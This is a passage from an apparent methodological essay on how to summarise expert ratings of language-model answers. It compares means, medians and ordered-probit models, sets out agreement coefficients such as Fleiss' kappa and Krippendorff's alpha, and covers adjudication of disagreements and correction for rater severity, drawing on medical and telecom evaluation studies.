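Such scales are common in medical education, where Jamieson (2004) argues in *Likert scales* against using means because the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". Jamieson recommends reporting the median (the middle rating) or the mode (the most common one), and using statistical tests based on ranks.

For an odd number of experts, the median depends only on the order of the ratings, so changing the values of the scale points while keeping their order can't reverse a ranking by medians. But the median ignores how bad the lowest ratings are. Model B's median would still be 5 if two of its five experts had given it a 1. In the earlier example of the outdated drug dose, the rating from the one doctor who was right lowers the mean to 4.6 but leaves the median at 5.

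Medians are also coarse. With five experts and whole-number ratings, only five medians are possible, so models will often tie. With an even number of experts, the median may fall between a 4 and a 5. The usual solution is to average the two, which assumes that the halfway point means something. Schnuerch and colleagues add that medians and rank tests are as misleading as means when neither set of ratings dominates.

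Defenders of the mean point to studies going back to the 1930s, which have found that standard tests such as analysis of variance give reliable results even when samples are small, the data are skewed or the scale is ordinal. If so, researchers don't need to avoid these tests just because their data come from a five-point scale.

This reply addresses whether a difference could be due to chance, but the original objection came from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's concerns about measurement, as Williams explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*. A large sample would not settle whether model A or B ranks higher. If a million experts rated them in the same proportions, B's lead would be statistically certain with the values 1 to 5, and A's lead would be equally certain with the values 0, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5. Robust tests can show that the two models' ratings really differ, but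 not which set of values is right.

### Ordered-probit models

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, checked every article that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. All those that analyzed ordinal data treated the scale points as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke instead recommend the ordered-probit model, which estimates the spacing from the data.

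The model assumes that each expert has a hidden judgment of quality that can take any value, and that the hidden judgments of a language model's answers follow a bell curve. Four thresholds cut the curve into five regions, one for each rating. If μ is the mean of the curve, σ its standard deviation and τₖ the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, then

P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ) / σ),

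where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The lowest region has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.

The shares of each rating determine the thresholds. Here are invented results for two language models:

| Rating | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 34% | 38% |
| 5 | 16% | 31% |

We can set the first model's hidden mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Since 16% of its ratings are 1s, the lowest threshold cuts off the lowest 16% of the curve, so it is at −1. In the same way, the other thresholds are at −0.5, 0 and 1. A rating of 4 therefore covers twice as much of the hidden scale as a 2 or a 3. Moving the curve up by 0.5 with the same thresholds gives the second model's share of each rating, so the estimated difference in quality is half a standard deviation. With real data, a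 computer finds the thresholds and shifts that fit best, and can also allow for severe experts and hard questions.

Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging ordinal ratings can produce three kinds of error. It can find a difference that does not exist (a false alarm), miss one that does, or reverse the order of two groups. As a graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) illustrates, these errors can arise when the hidden judgments of one group are more spread out than those of another. The following invented models have thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5:

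| Model | Hidden mean | Hidden standard deviation | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| Q | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| R | 4.8 | 2 | 4.13 |
| S | 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 |

P and Q have the same hidden mean, but their scores differ by half a point. P and S have the same score, though their hidden means differ widely, and P outscores R although R's hidden mean is higher. These mismatches occur even though the thresholds are evenly spaced, because a rating can't go above 5. A model with very uneven answers therefore loses points for its worst answers without gaining as many for its best. This matters most for strong models, whose ratings are mostly near the top of the scale.

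Babun and Oluş relied on averaging over ten anesthesiologists to make up for unequal steps, but Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measurements did not solve or even reduce the problem. More raters make a mean more precise, but they don't change the size of the steps. If all ten anesthesiologists give an answer a 4, the mean is 4 no matter how much better a 5 is than a 4.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested what the ordered-probit model adds in studies of computer-generated text. They fitted it to six sets of human ratings and used the results to simulate new experiments with known differences between systems. The ordered-probit model was always more likely to detect a difference than a comparable model with equal steps, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the equal-step model with 100. That would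 halve the experts' reading, but the reduction may be smaller with real ratings, because simulating the ratings with an ordered-probit model favored the same kind of model in the analysis.

Fitting such a model no longer takes special software, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial for the free program R. But small expert studies may have too few ratings. When every expert gives an answer a 5, as with GPT-4's answer on network architectures, the simplest version of the model estimates that answer's hidden quality as infinite. More complex versions avoid this by assuming that answers don't differ too much in quality. The model also assumes a bell curve instead of equal steps, and a different curve would give different thresholds.

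A bell curve with no upper limit is also a questionable model of correctness, because an answer with no errors can't become more correct, whereas a telephone line can always sound a little better. If P's answers are consistently almost perfect and R's vary from perfect to badly wrong, most users would want P, and the MOS ranks P higher. R's higher hidden mean depends on crediting its best answers with quality beyond the top of the scale.

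### Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that averages can reverse a rater's true preference even when the steps are equal. They borrow the idea of utility from economics, which here means how good a text seems to a rater, as a number that can take any value. They assume that raters prefer the system with the higher expected utility, the average over all the texts it might produce. On a five-point scale, raters have to round, and in the argument they always round up:

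| | Utilities of two answers | Mean utility | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| Model Y | 3.1, 4.1 | 3.6 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |

The rater prefers X, but Y gets the higher score because rounding adds an average of 0.9 to Y's answers and only 0.1 to X's. In general, the ranking reverses when rounding favors the worse model by more than the difference in utility. Rounding always adds less than one point, so this can happen only when the models' utilities differ by less than one point. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such small differences are common, because new systems are often only slightly better than existing ones.

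The proof is correct, but the example works only if the answers fall at carefully chosen points on the scale. When answers vary more smoothly, rounding shifts both models' average scores by about the same amount. If the utilities of each model's answers follow a bell curve that lies well away from the ends of the scale and has a standard deviation of half a step, rounding changes the gap between the models by less than 0.01 points. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a step, it can change the gap by almost 0.2 points. Rounding is therefore a serious problem mainly when the answers are nearly uniform in quality or when there are very few of them.

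Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's other objections apply to averages on any scale, including a continuous one. Raters may not want to maximize average utility. A company might reject a chatbot that occasionally produces offensive text, or a hospital one that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose, however good its other answers are. Averaging over several raters also requires that they agree on the best and worst possible answers and give those answers the same values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think that reference examples of a correct and an incorrect text could produce this agreement in translation but not in story writing, where good texts vary too much. Factual questions with a short, well-defined answer seem closer to translation.

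Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested the usual method. Ninety online workers each read stories written for five prompts by a human and by four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and rated them from 1 to 5. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results: each version would beat the next smaller one, the human would beat the smallest version, and the human and the largest version would be about equal. The ratings confirmed only two of these results. Another method, in which the workers estimated the probability that one system was the better writer, confirmed all five.

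The failure was only partial, because each larger version of GPT-3 still got a higher average than the next smaller one, by 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points. The last two gaps were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out low statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) as the reason, because they calculate that it was close to 100% for gaps of the size they observed. But with that much power, those gaps should have been significant. The workers also rated the largest version above the human writer, which might be a distortion of the scale or their actual preference. The experiment is some evidence against average ratings of stories, but it doesn't show that unequal steps or rounding caused the problem, and it did not involve experts or factual answers.

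### Steps in correctness

For correctness, the effect of each step on someone who relies on the answer matters more than how far apart experts perceive the labels to be. A patient may lose little if an answer gets a 4 instead of a 5 because it omits a detail, but a great deal if it gets a 1 instead of a 2 because the dose is dangerous. An ordered-probit model can't estimate this difference because ratings contain no information about what happens to the patient. Researchers have to choose a value for each label themselves, preferably before they see the ratings. They can then check whether the ranking of the language models depends on those values.

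Published averages are sometimes enough to check whether a ranking depends on the spacing of the scale. In the Ericsson study, GPT-4 beat Bard by 4.6 to 4.1. If the ratings 1 to 5 are replaced with the values 0, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, which penalize the worst answers heavily, the new averages depend on the individual ratings. The least favorable ratings for GPT-4 that fit the published table are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 on the first question and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 on the last. Bard does best if none of its ratings is below 3. In that worst case for GPT-4, it would still lead Bard by 4.63 to 4.55. Because the study used only four questions, the choice of questions is a better reason to doubt GPT-4's lead than the spacing of the scale.

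The larger gap in Babun and Oluş's study, where Gemini averaged 4.73 and ChatGPT 2.89, is even harder to reverse. At most 6.75% of Gemini's ratings can have been 1s, since a larger share would have pulled its average below 4.73 even if all the others were 5s. Even if Gemini had that many 1s and ChatGPT had none, the step from 1 to 2 would have to be about 28 times as large as each of the other steps before ChatGPT could overtake Gemini.

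## Disagreement that the average hides

A MOS of 4.2 from five experts can come from exactly five sets of ratings. Five 5s would add up to 25, and a MOS of 4.2 means that the ratings add up to 21, so the experts took off four points between them. They could have done so in these ways:

- 1, 5, 5, 5, 5
- 2, 4, 5, 5, 5
- 3, 3, 5, 5, 5
- 3, 4, 4, 5, 5
- 4, 4, 4, 4, 5

Four of the sixteen answers in the Ericsson study have this score. More sets of ratings can produce the same mean when the mean is near the middle of the scale or the panel is larger. Eleven sets could give the 2.8 that GPT-3.5 received for its answer on spectrum layers, and fifteen could give a MOS of 4.2 from ten experts.

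Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 have the same average as ratings of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which is 4.2. In the first set, the experts agree that the answer is good but could be slightly better. In the second, four experts see nothing wrong and one rejects the answer outright. That expert may have misread it, or may be the only one who noticed an error.

Some errors are easy to miss. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023) describe a melanoma 1.2 mm deep, with no ulceration and no spread to the lymph nodes. ChatGPT staged it as IA instead of IB, and the answer got the lowest possible rating. A doctor who rarely treats melanoma could easily have accepted the answer.

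How seriously to take a lone 1 depends on how often experts spot that kind of error and how often they reject a good answer by mistake. Suppose that one answer in ten contains an error so subtle that each expert has only a 20% chance of spotting it, and that each expert wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. If the experts work independently, the chance that exactly one of the five rejects the answer is

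- 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for an answer with the error
- 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.048 for a correct answer.

Among all answers that exactly one expert rejects, the share with a real error is then (0.1 × 0.41) / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.048), or about 49%. If experts wrongly reject 5% of correct answers instead of 1%, the share drops to 18%. If each expert has a 90% chance of spotting the error, a lone rejection is almost certainly a mistake, because the others would have noticed the error too. These rates are invented, but the MOS is 4.2 in every case, so readers can't tell from it whether the dissenting expert is wrong or has found an error the others missed.

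### How the mean limits the spread

The mean does restrict how far the experts can disagree. For any rating r from 1 to 5, the product (r − 1)(5 − r) is zero at the two ends of the scale and positive in between, so its average over the panel can't be negative. If m is the MOS, this average equals 6m − 5 minus the mean of the squared ratings. The variance v is the mean of the squared ratings minus m², which gives

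v ≤ (m − 1)(5 − m).

The variance reaches this upper limit only if every rating is a 1 or a 5. For a MOS of 4.2, the limit is 2.56, which is the variance of the ratings 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) also gives a formula for the smallest possible variance when ratings are whole numbers (QoE means quality of experience). For a MOS of 4.2, the minimum is 0.16, which is the variance of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5.

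The SOS parameter a, which helped earlier to choose a confidence interval, is the actual variance divided by this limit. Here are all five sets, with two other measures of disagreement:

| Ratings | Variance | a | Pairs of experts who agree (of 10) | Average squared gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.56 | 1 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1.36 | 0.53 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 4 | 2.4 |
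| 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.4 |

The variance can be at most 4 for a MOS of 3, but only about 1 for Gemini's 4.73 in Babun and Oluş's study. Even when experts are as divided as the mean allows, their ratings therefore vary less for a strong model than for a mediocre one. A small standard deviation is partly a result of the high MOS itself, which is another reason to be careful with the separate standard deviations that the ITU advises against.

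According to the SOS hypothesis, *a* is roughly constant for all samples in a test of one kind of service. *From QoS Distributions to QoE Distributions* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2020) cites values of 0.25 for waiting times on the web, 0.3 for video that people rated online on their own devices, and 0.1 for video in a controlled laboratory. If the hypothesis holds, engineers who know *a* can estimate the spread of the ratings from the MOS alone. With an *a* of 0.25 and a MOS of 4.2, the variance would be 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, close to the variance of the ratings 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

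The hypothesis is less plausible for expert ratings of factual answers, where a panel may agree about most answers and disagree about a few. Suppose a study has two answers, one rated 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and the other rated 4, 4, 4, 4, 5. The fitting method that Nawała and colleagues describe would give *a* = 0.53 for the study, which is far from the value for either answer.

### How agreement coefficients work

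An agreement coefficient summarizes disagreement over a whole study. Soman and Ranjani H G used Fleiss' kappa, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each answer, find the share of pairs of experts who gave it the same rating. Five experts form ten pairs.
2. Average these shares over all the answers to get the observed agreement, P.
3. Find the share of all ratings that fall on each point of the scale, square these shares and add them up. The result is the agreement expected by chance, C.
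4. Compute kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted criteria for marking medical answers into factual, procedural and normative ones. Their observed agreement was 0.80, but most of the criteria were normative, so they would have reached 0.65 by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.43.

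Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the points on the rating scale. If five experts rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, six of the ten pairs of ratings agree. Six pairs also agree when the ratings are 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, although one expert rejects the answer. Ratings of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 show milder disagreement than that, but they lower kappa more because only two pairs agree.

Other coefficients take the size of the gaps into account:

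- **Weighted kappa** compares two raters and gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. For larger panels, researchers can average it over pairs of raters, as Malekzadeh and colleagues did.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. In the ordinal version, the distance between two points depends on how many of the study's ratings lie between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps.
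- **The intraclass correlation (ICC)**, which the spine surgeons' study used, treats the ratings as evenly spaced numbers.

Two invented studies, each with five experts and two answers, show how much the choice matters:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Ratings of the other answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.39 | 0.39 |
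| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| ICC | 0.96 | 0.38 |

The experts in study A agree that one answer is good and the other bad. In study B, one expert rejects an answer that the other four consider excellent. Kappa is the same for both studies because they have the same number of agreeing pairs.

Steady differences in severity also lower Fleiss' kappa. In the earlier example of four listeners and three telephone circuits, every listener rated circuit A one point above B, and B above C, but Fleiss' kappa is exactly 0 because lenient and severe listeners rarely chose the same number. For the same ratings, an ICC that ignores these differences is 0.93, and one that counts them as disagreement is 0.74. A paper that reports an ICC should therefore state which version it is.

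### What the Ericsson kappa shows

The kappa of 0.316 in the Ericsson study implies that at least 45% of the pairs of expert ratings matched. Chance agreement on a five-point scale can't be lower than 0.2, so the observed agreement was at least 0.316 + (1 − 0.316) × 0.2 = 0.45.

The kappa of 0.316 doesn't show how far apart the experts' ratings were when they differed, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. It also doesn't show whether the experts disagreed about which model was best. The four listeners had a kappa of 0 even though they ranked the circuits in the same order, so the five telecom experts might have largely agreed on the ranking too. Soman and Ranjani H G calculated a single kappa for all sixteen answers, so readers can't tell whether the experts split over Bard's answer on modem steering. Reporting an ordinal alpha would have been better, and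 reporting the individual ratings would have been better still.

Like the ICC, other coefficients fall when the ratings vary little. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of advice about drug treatment, three evaluators chose between a physician's response and a chatbot's for 70 questions, and preferred the physician's in 69, 68 and 70 cases. The paper reports an alpha of 0.943 for these preferences. If the three dissenting choices fell on different questions, we get this value by coding each response as preferred or not preferred, which splits the codes evenly between the two categories. Coding each choice as "physician" or "chatbot" instead gives an alpha of about −0.01, because almost every code is then "physician" and chance alone would produce nearly perfect agreement.

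Reporting the observed agreement beside a low coefficient helps readers tell whether the experts really disagree.

### Good averages with wrong answers among them

An average over many answers can hide bad ones even if no two experts disagree. For example, in a study from early 2023 by Goodman and colleagues, 33 physicians from 17 specialties wrote 180 questions, which had to have clear, uncontroversial answers. An investigator put the questions to ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and each physician rated the answers to their own questions from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct).

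The mean was 4.4, between "more correct than incorrect" and "nearly all correct", and the median was 5. But 36 answers scored 2 or less, including 15 (8.3%) rated completely incorrect, while 71 (39.4%) were rated completely correct. The standard deviation was 1.7. By the same limit as before, applied to a six-point scale, the variance was 1.7² / (3.4 × 1.6) = 53% of the largest possible for a mean of 4.4. The published range for the middle half of the scores, 1 to 6, must be wrong, because only 20% of the answers scored 2 or less, so the lower end has to be above 2.

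Only one physician rated each answer, so this spread is across answers and doesn't measure disagreement between experts. We can't tell how many of the 15 rejected answers a second specialist would have accepted, or how many errors the physicians missed in the others.

Two features of the study made the summary figures look better. The physicians also rated completeness from 1 to 3, but skipped answers that were completely incorrect. The mean of 2.4 leaves out these 15 answers, and counting each as a 1 would have lowered it to 2.3. Goodman and colleagues also added 104 questions on melanoma, cancer immunotherapy and common conditions, which two senior authors wrote and rated. ChatGPT did better on these, and the combined mean was 4.8. The abstract gives the combined median of 5.5 rather than the median of 5 for the physicians' original questions.

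In *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* (2023), six physicians rated the correctness of the same 25 answers, so their disagreement is visible. The mean rating was 3.49 out of 5, but only four answers got a "good" or "very good" from all six physicians, and 13 got a "bad" or "very bad" from at least one.

Of the 150 ratings, 35 were "bad" or "very bad". These fell on 13 answers, so on average fewer than three of the six physicians objected to each of those answers. If the physicians had always agreed on which answers were bad, the 35 ratings would have fallen on about six answers. The mean of 3.49 doesn't show whether the objections were right, which a patient or doctor who relied on ChatGPT would want to know.

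### Why experts disagree

Disagreement can come from slips, unequal knowledge, unclear questions or a real dispute within the profession. These causes look the same in the ratings but call for different responses.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing language models, offers the largest body of evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments in it by 186 physicians, who decided whether a model's response met a given criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Removing the judgments of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

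Differences in strictness between physicians therefore don't explain most of this disagreement. They may explain more of it in five-point ratings, where strict and lenient physicians can differ in more ways than by choosing "met" or "not met". In 94.1% of the cases, only two physicians judged the response, so when they disagreed there was no majority.

Some disagreement may come from slips, such as overlooking a line, mixing up two answers or clicking the wrong number. Researchers can detect slips by showing an expert some answers twice and checking whether the ratings change. None of the physicians in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 81.8% comes from slips and passing moods, though it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only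 53% of the time for samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer.

**Unequal knowledge.** In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three evaluators had different levels of expertise and looked for factual errors in the same 140 responses:

| Evaluator | Chatbot responses with an error | Physician responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
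| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert found errors in three times as many of the physicians' responses as the beginner did, which suggests that some errors take experience to recognize. But the beginner found more errors in the chatbot's responses than the advanced evaluator did. With only one person at each level, we can't separate expertise from personal habits, and some of the beginner's "errors" may have been correct statements. The evaluators agreed much less about where the errors were (alpha = 0.486) than about which response was better. An overall rating can hide this disagreement, because people may agree that an answer is worse without agreeing on what is wrong with it.

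**Unclear questions.** Suppose a user asks for a safe dose without giving their age or weight. One physician may judge the answer as advice to a typical adult, while another marks it down because the chatbot should have asked. In HealthBench, a separate group process among physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed about them:

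| Conversation | Cases | Rate of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Researchers can have someone outside the panel read the questions first and add whatever a specialist would need to know. This is unlikely to remove most disagreement, because the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation.

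Surprisingly, physicians did not disagree more where medicine itself is uncertain. Of the seven groups of criteria, the one on hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2%, and the one on seeking context had the highest, at 30.0%. Perhaps physicians agreed that a response to a medically uncertain question should admit the uncertainty, and could easily check whether it did. A panel might be more divided when rating a definite recommendation, such as whether to operate.

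When specialists are divided, the mean may describe a view that none of them holds. If three surgeons recommend an operation and two think it dangerous, they might rate an answer recommending it 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The MOS would be 3.4, although none of the surgeons thinks the answer is mediocre.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that have two defensible answers. The questions include moral dilemmas, matters of taste, cultural norms and "known unknowns", which science has not yet settled. Where the researchers had data on people's answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% chose the same side.

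They gave the questions to five language models. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but much more likely to favor one side when they acted as judges and rated answers written for each side. The prompts explicitly allowed a neutral answer or a tie, because in early trials GPT-4o had seldom stayed neutral without that option. Researchers who replace a divided panel with a language model may therefore get a clear verdict on a question that has no clear answer.

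### When more than one rating is reasonable

A form that accepts only one number can also create disagreement or hide it. Suppose five experts all think an answer could reasonably get a 4 or a 5. If three happen to choose 4 and two choose 5, only four of the ten pairs of ratings match, although the experts have the same opinion. The ratings would be identical if three experts were sure the answer deserved a 4 and two were sure it deserved a 5.

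Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition "rating indeterminacy". They propose letting raters tick every rating they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. If five experts all tick both 4 and 5, they agree completely, and a researcher can see that the boundary between the two labels is unclear.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, divides the variation in ratings into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose one option. It proves that even if raters never make mistakes, it is generally impossible to work out their response sets (all the ratings they would find reasonable) from single choices. The exception is a form with a separate option for every combination of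 ratings that someone might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" for raters who could accept either answer.

In their simulations, one rating per item on a complete form, which included such options, was as useful for choosing an automated judge as three ratings per item on an incomplete one. A five-point scale has too many possible combinations to list, but an expert could still tick two boxes or mark a range.

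Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models to study how to choose the model that best reproduces human ratings, so that it can replace the human raters. The judges they chose by agreement with single ratings performed up to 31% worse than those they chose with response sets, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. People and language models settle borderline cases differently when they have to pick one option, so a model can match the single ratings well for the wrong reasons.

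The results are about choosing an automated judge, not the accuracy of a mean opinion score. But they are relevant to any panel whose ratings will serve as the standard for a language model, because an average of single ratings doesn't show whether the panel was undecided or divided.

### Settling disagreements before averaging

Adjudication means reviewing the ratings on which experts disagree and settling them before computing the average. The researchers behind *KnowVis*, the study of AI-generated images, decided in advance to review the three annotators' ratings only where they were more than one point apart:

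| Initial ratings | Share | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 57.02% | Accepted |
| Highest and lowest one point apart | 30.17% | Combined without review |
| Two or more points apart | 12.81% | Reviewed and settled |

Only about one rating item in eight needed a second look, so adjudication doesn't have to take much of the experts' time. The researchers rightly computed their alpha of 0.72 from the initial ratings, since raters naturally agree after settling their differences. However, the annotators could see evidence from an automated judge while they rated, which may have brought their ratings closer together even when that evidence was wrong.

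Under the *KnowVis* rule, all five sets of ratings that give a MOS of 4.2 would go to review except 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. If the expert who gave the lone 1 can show that the answer contains a serious error, the others should lower their ratings, and the MOS should end up near 1. If that expert misread the answer, the MOS should rise to about 5.

The rule has two weaknesses for factual answers. It can't find an error that all the experts missed, since their ratings agree. It also ignores one-point gaps, which can be important. On Rogasch and colleagues' scale for answers about PET/CT, only one point separates "relevant aspects are inconsistent" from "potentially harmful". For correctness, it would be better to review every answer in which any expert reports an error, however close the ratings are.

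The review should depend on evidence, because a majority vote would overrule the one expert who may be right. It helps if experts write down their reasons when they rate, since colleagues can't check a score alone. One of Goodman and colleagues' physicians gave a 3 out of 6 to an answer on oral antibiotics for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection. The physician explained that the answer listed drugs that can't be taken by mouth and left out one of the most important oral ones. Any colleague can check both claims in a few minutes.

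Shiferaw, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a more formal procedure in *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*. Five investigators independently scored ChatGPT's answers to 18 healthcare questions on a four-point scale, then compared their scores by the Delphi method. In a typical Delphi study, participants see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds, usually without knowing who said what. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague. The summary should include reasons as well as numbers, because otherwise a lone expert who noticed an error may give in to the majority without anyone else having looked at it.

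What the experts do during a review also helps to identify the cause of their disagreement:

| What happens in the review | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An expert changes the rating on rereading the answer | Slip | Correct the rating |
| Experts change their ratings after seeing a source | Unequal knowledge | Average the new ratings and publish the old ones too |
| Experts find that they understood the question or a label differently | Unclear wording | Rewrite it and collect new ratings |
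| Experts still disagree with the same facts before them | Professional dispute | Leave the ratings as they are and describe both positions |

When experts have a real dispute, pressing them to agree would create a false consensus. Some disagreements in HealthBench may be real disputes, but the effect of missing context suggests that better information could resolve at least some others.

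## Rater bias and the influence of the other answers

Some experts rate almost every answer lower than their colleagues do. This tendency is called severity, and its opposite is called leniency. How much either distorts a mean opinion score depends on which experts rated which answers.

A consistently harsh or lenient rater does little harm in a balanced design. If one of five experts rates everything a point too low, every MOS falls by 1/5 = 0.2. Two models that would otherwise have scored 4.4 and 3.9 get 4.2 and 3.7, so the gap between them is still half a point.

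Rater bias does much more harm when different experts rate different models. Suppose models A and B both deserve a 4.0. If an expert who rates half a point low reads only A's answers, and one who rates half a point high reads only B's, A scores 3.5 and B scores 4.5. If each expert reads more answers, the error margins shrink and the false gap between the models looks more certain.

Differences of this size are realistic. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, measured severity in nine sets of video ratings on the usual five-point scale. Viewers typically ranged from 0.6 points below the panel's average to 0.6 points above it, and the most severe viewer was 1.18 points below. In an earlier study of 114 viewers, age, gender, eyesight and experience with video calls explained little of such differences. Researchers therefore have to estimate severity from the ratings themselves.

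### Estimating and subtracting bias

Video engineers now have a standard way to do this. It goes back to a model that Li and Bampis (2016) proposed in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, reduced it to three parts:

rating = quality of the item + bias of the rater + noise

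The bias is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. The noise is random and typically larger for less consistent raters. *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015) reports that when several experiments asked people to rate the same videos more than once, none of them exactly repeated their earlier scores.

The simplest way to remove bias comes from ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2021), also known as P.913:

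1. Compute the mean rating of each item.
2. Subtract that mean from every rating of the item.
3. Average what is left for each rater. This is the rater's bias.
4. Subtract the bias from all of that rater's ratings.

Applied to the earlier example of four listeners and three telephone circuits, the procedure gives these corrected ratings:

| | Bias | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
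| Listener 1 | +0.83 | 4.17 | 3.17 | 1.17 |
| Listener 2 | +0.17 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Listener 3 | −0.17 | 4.17 | 3.17 | 1.17 |
| Listener 4 | −0.83 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Mean | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation before | | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation after | | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The three means are the same as before. When everyone has rated everything, the biases always add up to zero, so subtracting them can't change a mean. But the ratings of each circuit are now much closer together, and the usual 95% margin for circuit A shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.3. (That is slightly too narrow, because the same twelve ratings also had to supply the estimates of bias.)

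The narrower interval is right for comparing circuits that the same people rated. It is too narrow for predicting another panel's score, because four other listeners might be harsher on average. A paper that subtracts bias should therefore state which of these two uses its error margins are meant for.

Subtracting rater bias brings a modest gain in real data. Janowski and Pinson compared every pair of clips within six experiments on high-definition television, before and after the subtraction. The difference became statistically significant in 2.69% of the pairs and stopped being significant in 0.08%, and no result reversed.

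The method has since become established. According to *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (Pinson, 2025), ITU created P.913 for experimental methods and merged it into its main video standard, P.910, once experts trusted those methods. The 2023 edition of P.910 covers both plain subtraction and a more elaborate version that also accounts for each rater's consistency.

In small panels, the ITU procedure can understate a rater's severity because the panel mean includes that rater's own scores. If one expert in a panel of five rates a point lower than the other four, the procedure gives a bias of −0.8. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) instead compares each rater with the mean of the others, which would give −1, a better measure of the expert's severity.

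### When some ratings are missing

Subtraction is most useful when experts have rated different answers, but then some answers must be rated by more than one expert. If the strict expert rates only model A and the lenient one rates only model B, each item's mean is just one person's rating. The difference between the rating and the mean in step 2 is then zero, so both biases come out as zero and the false one-point gap remains.

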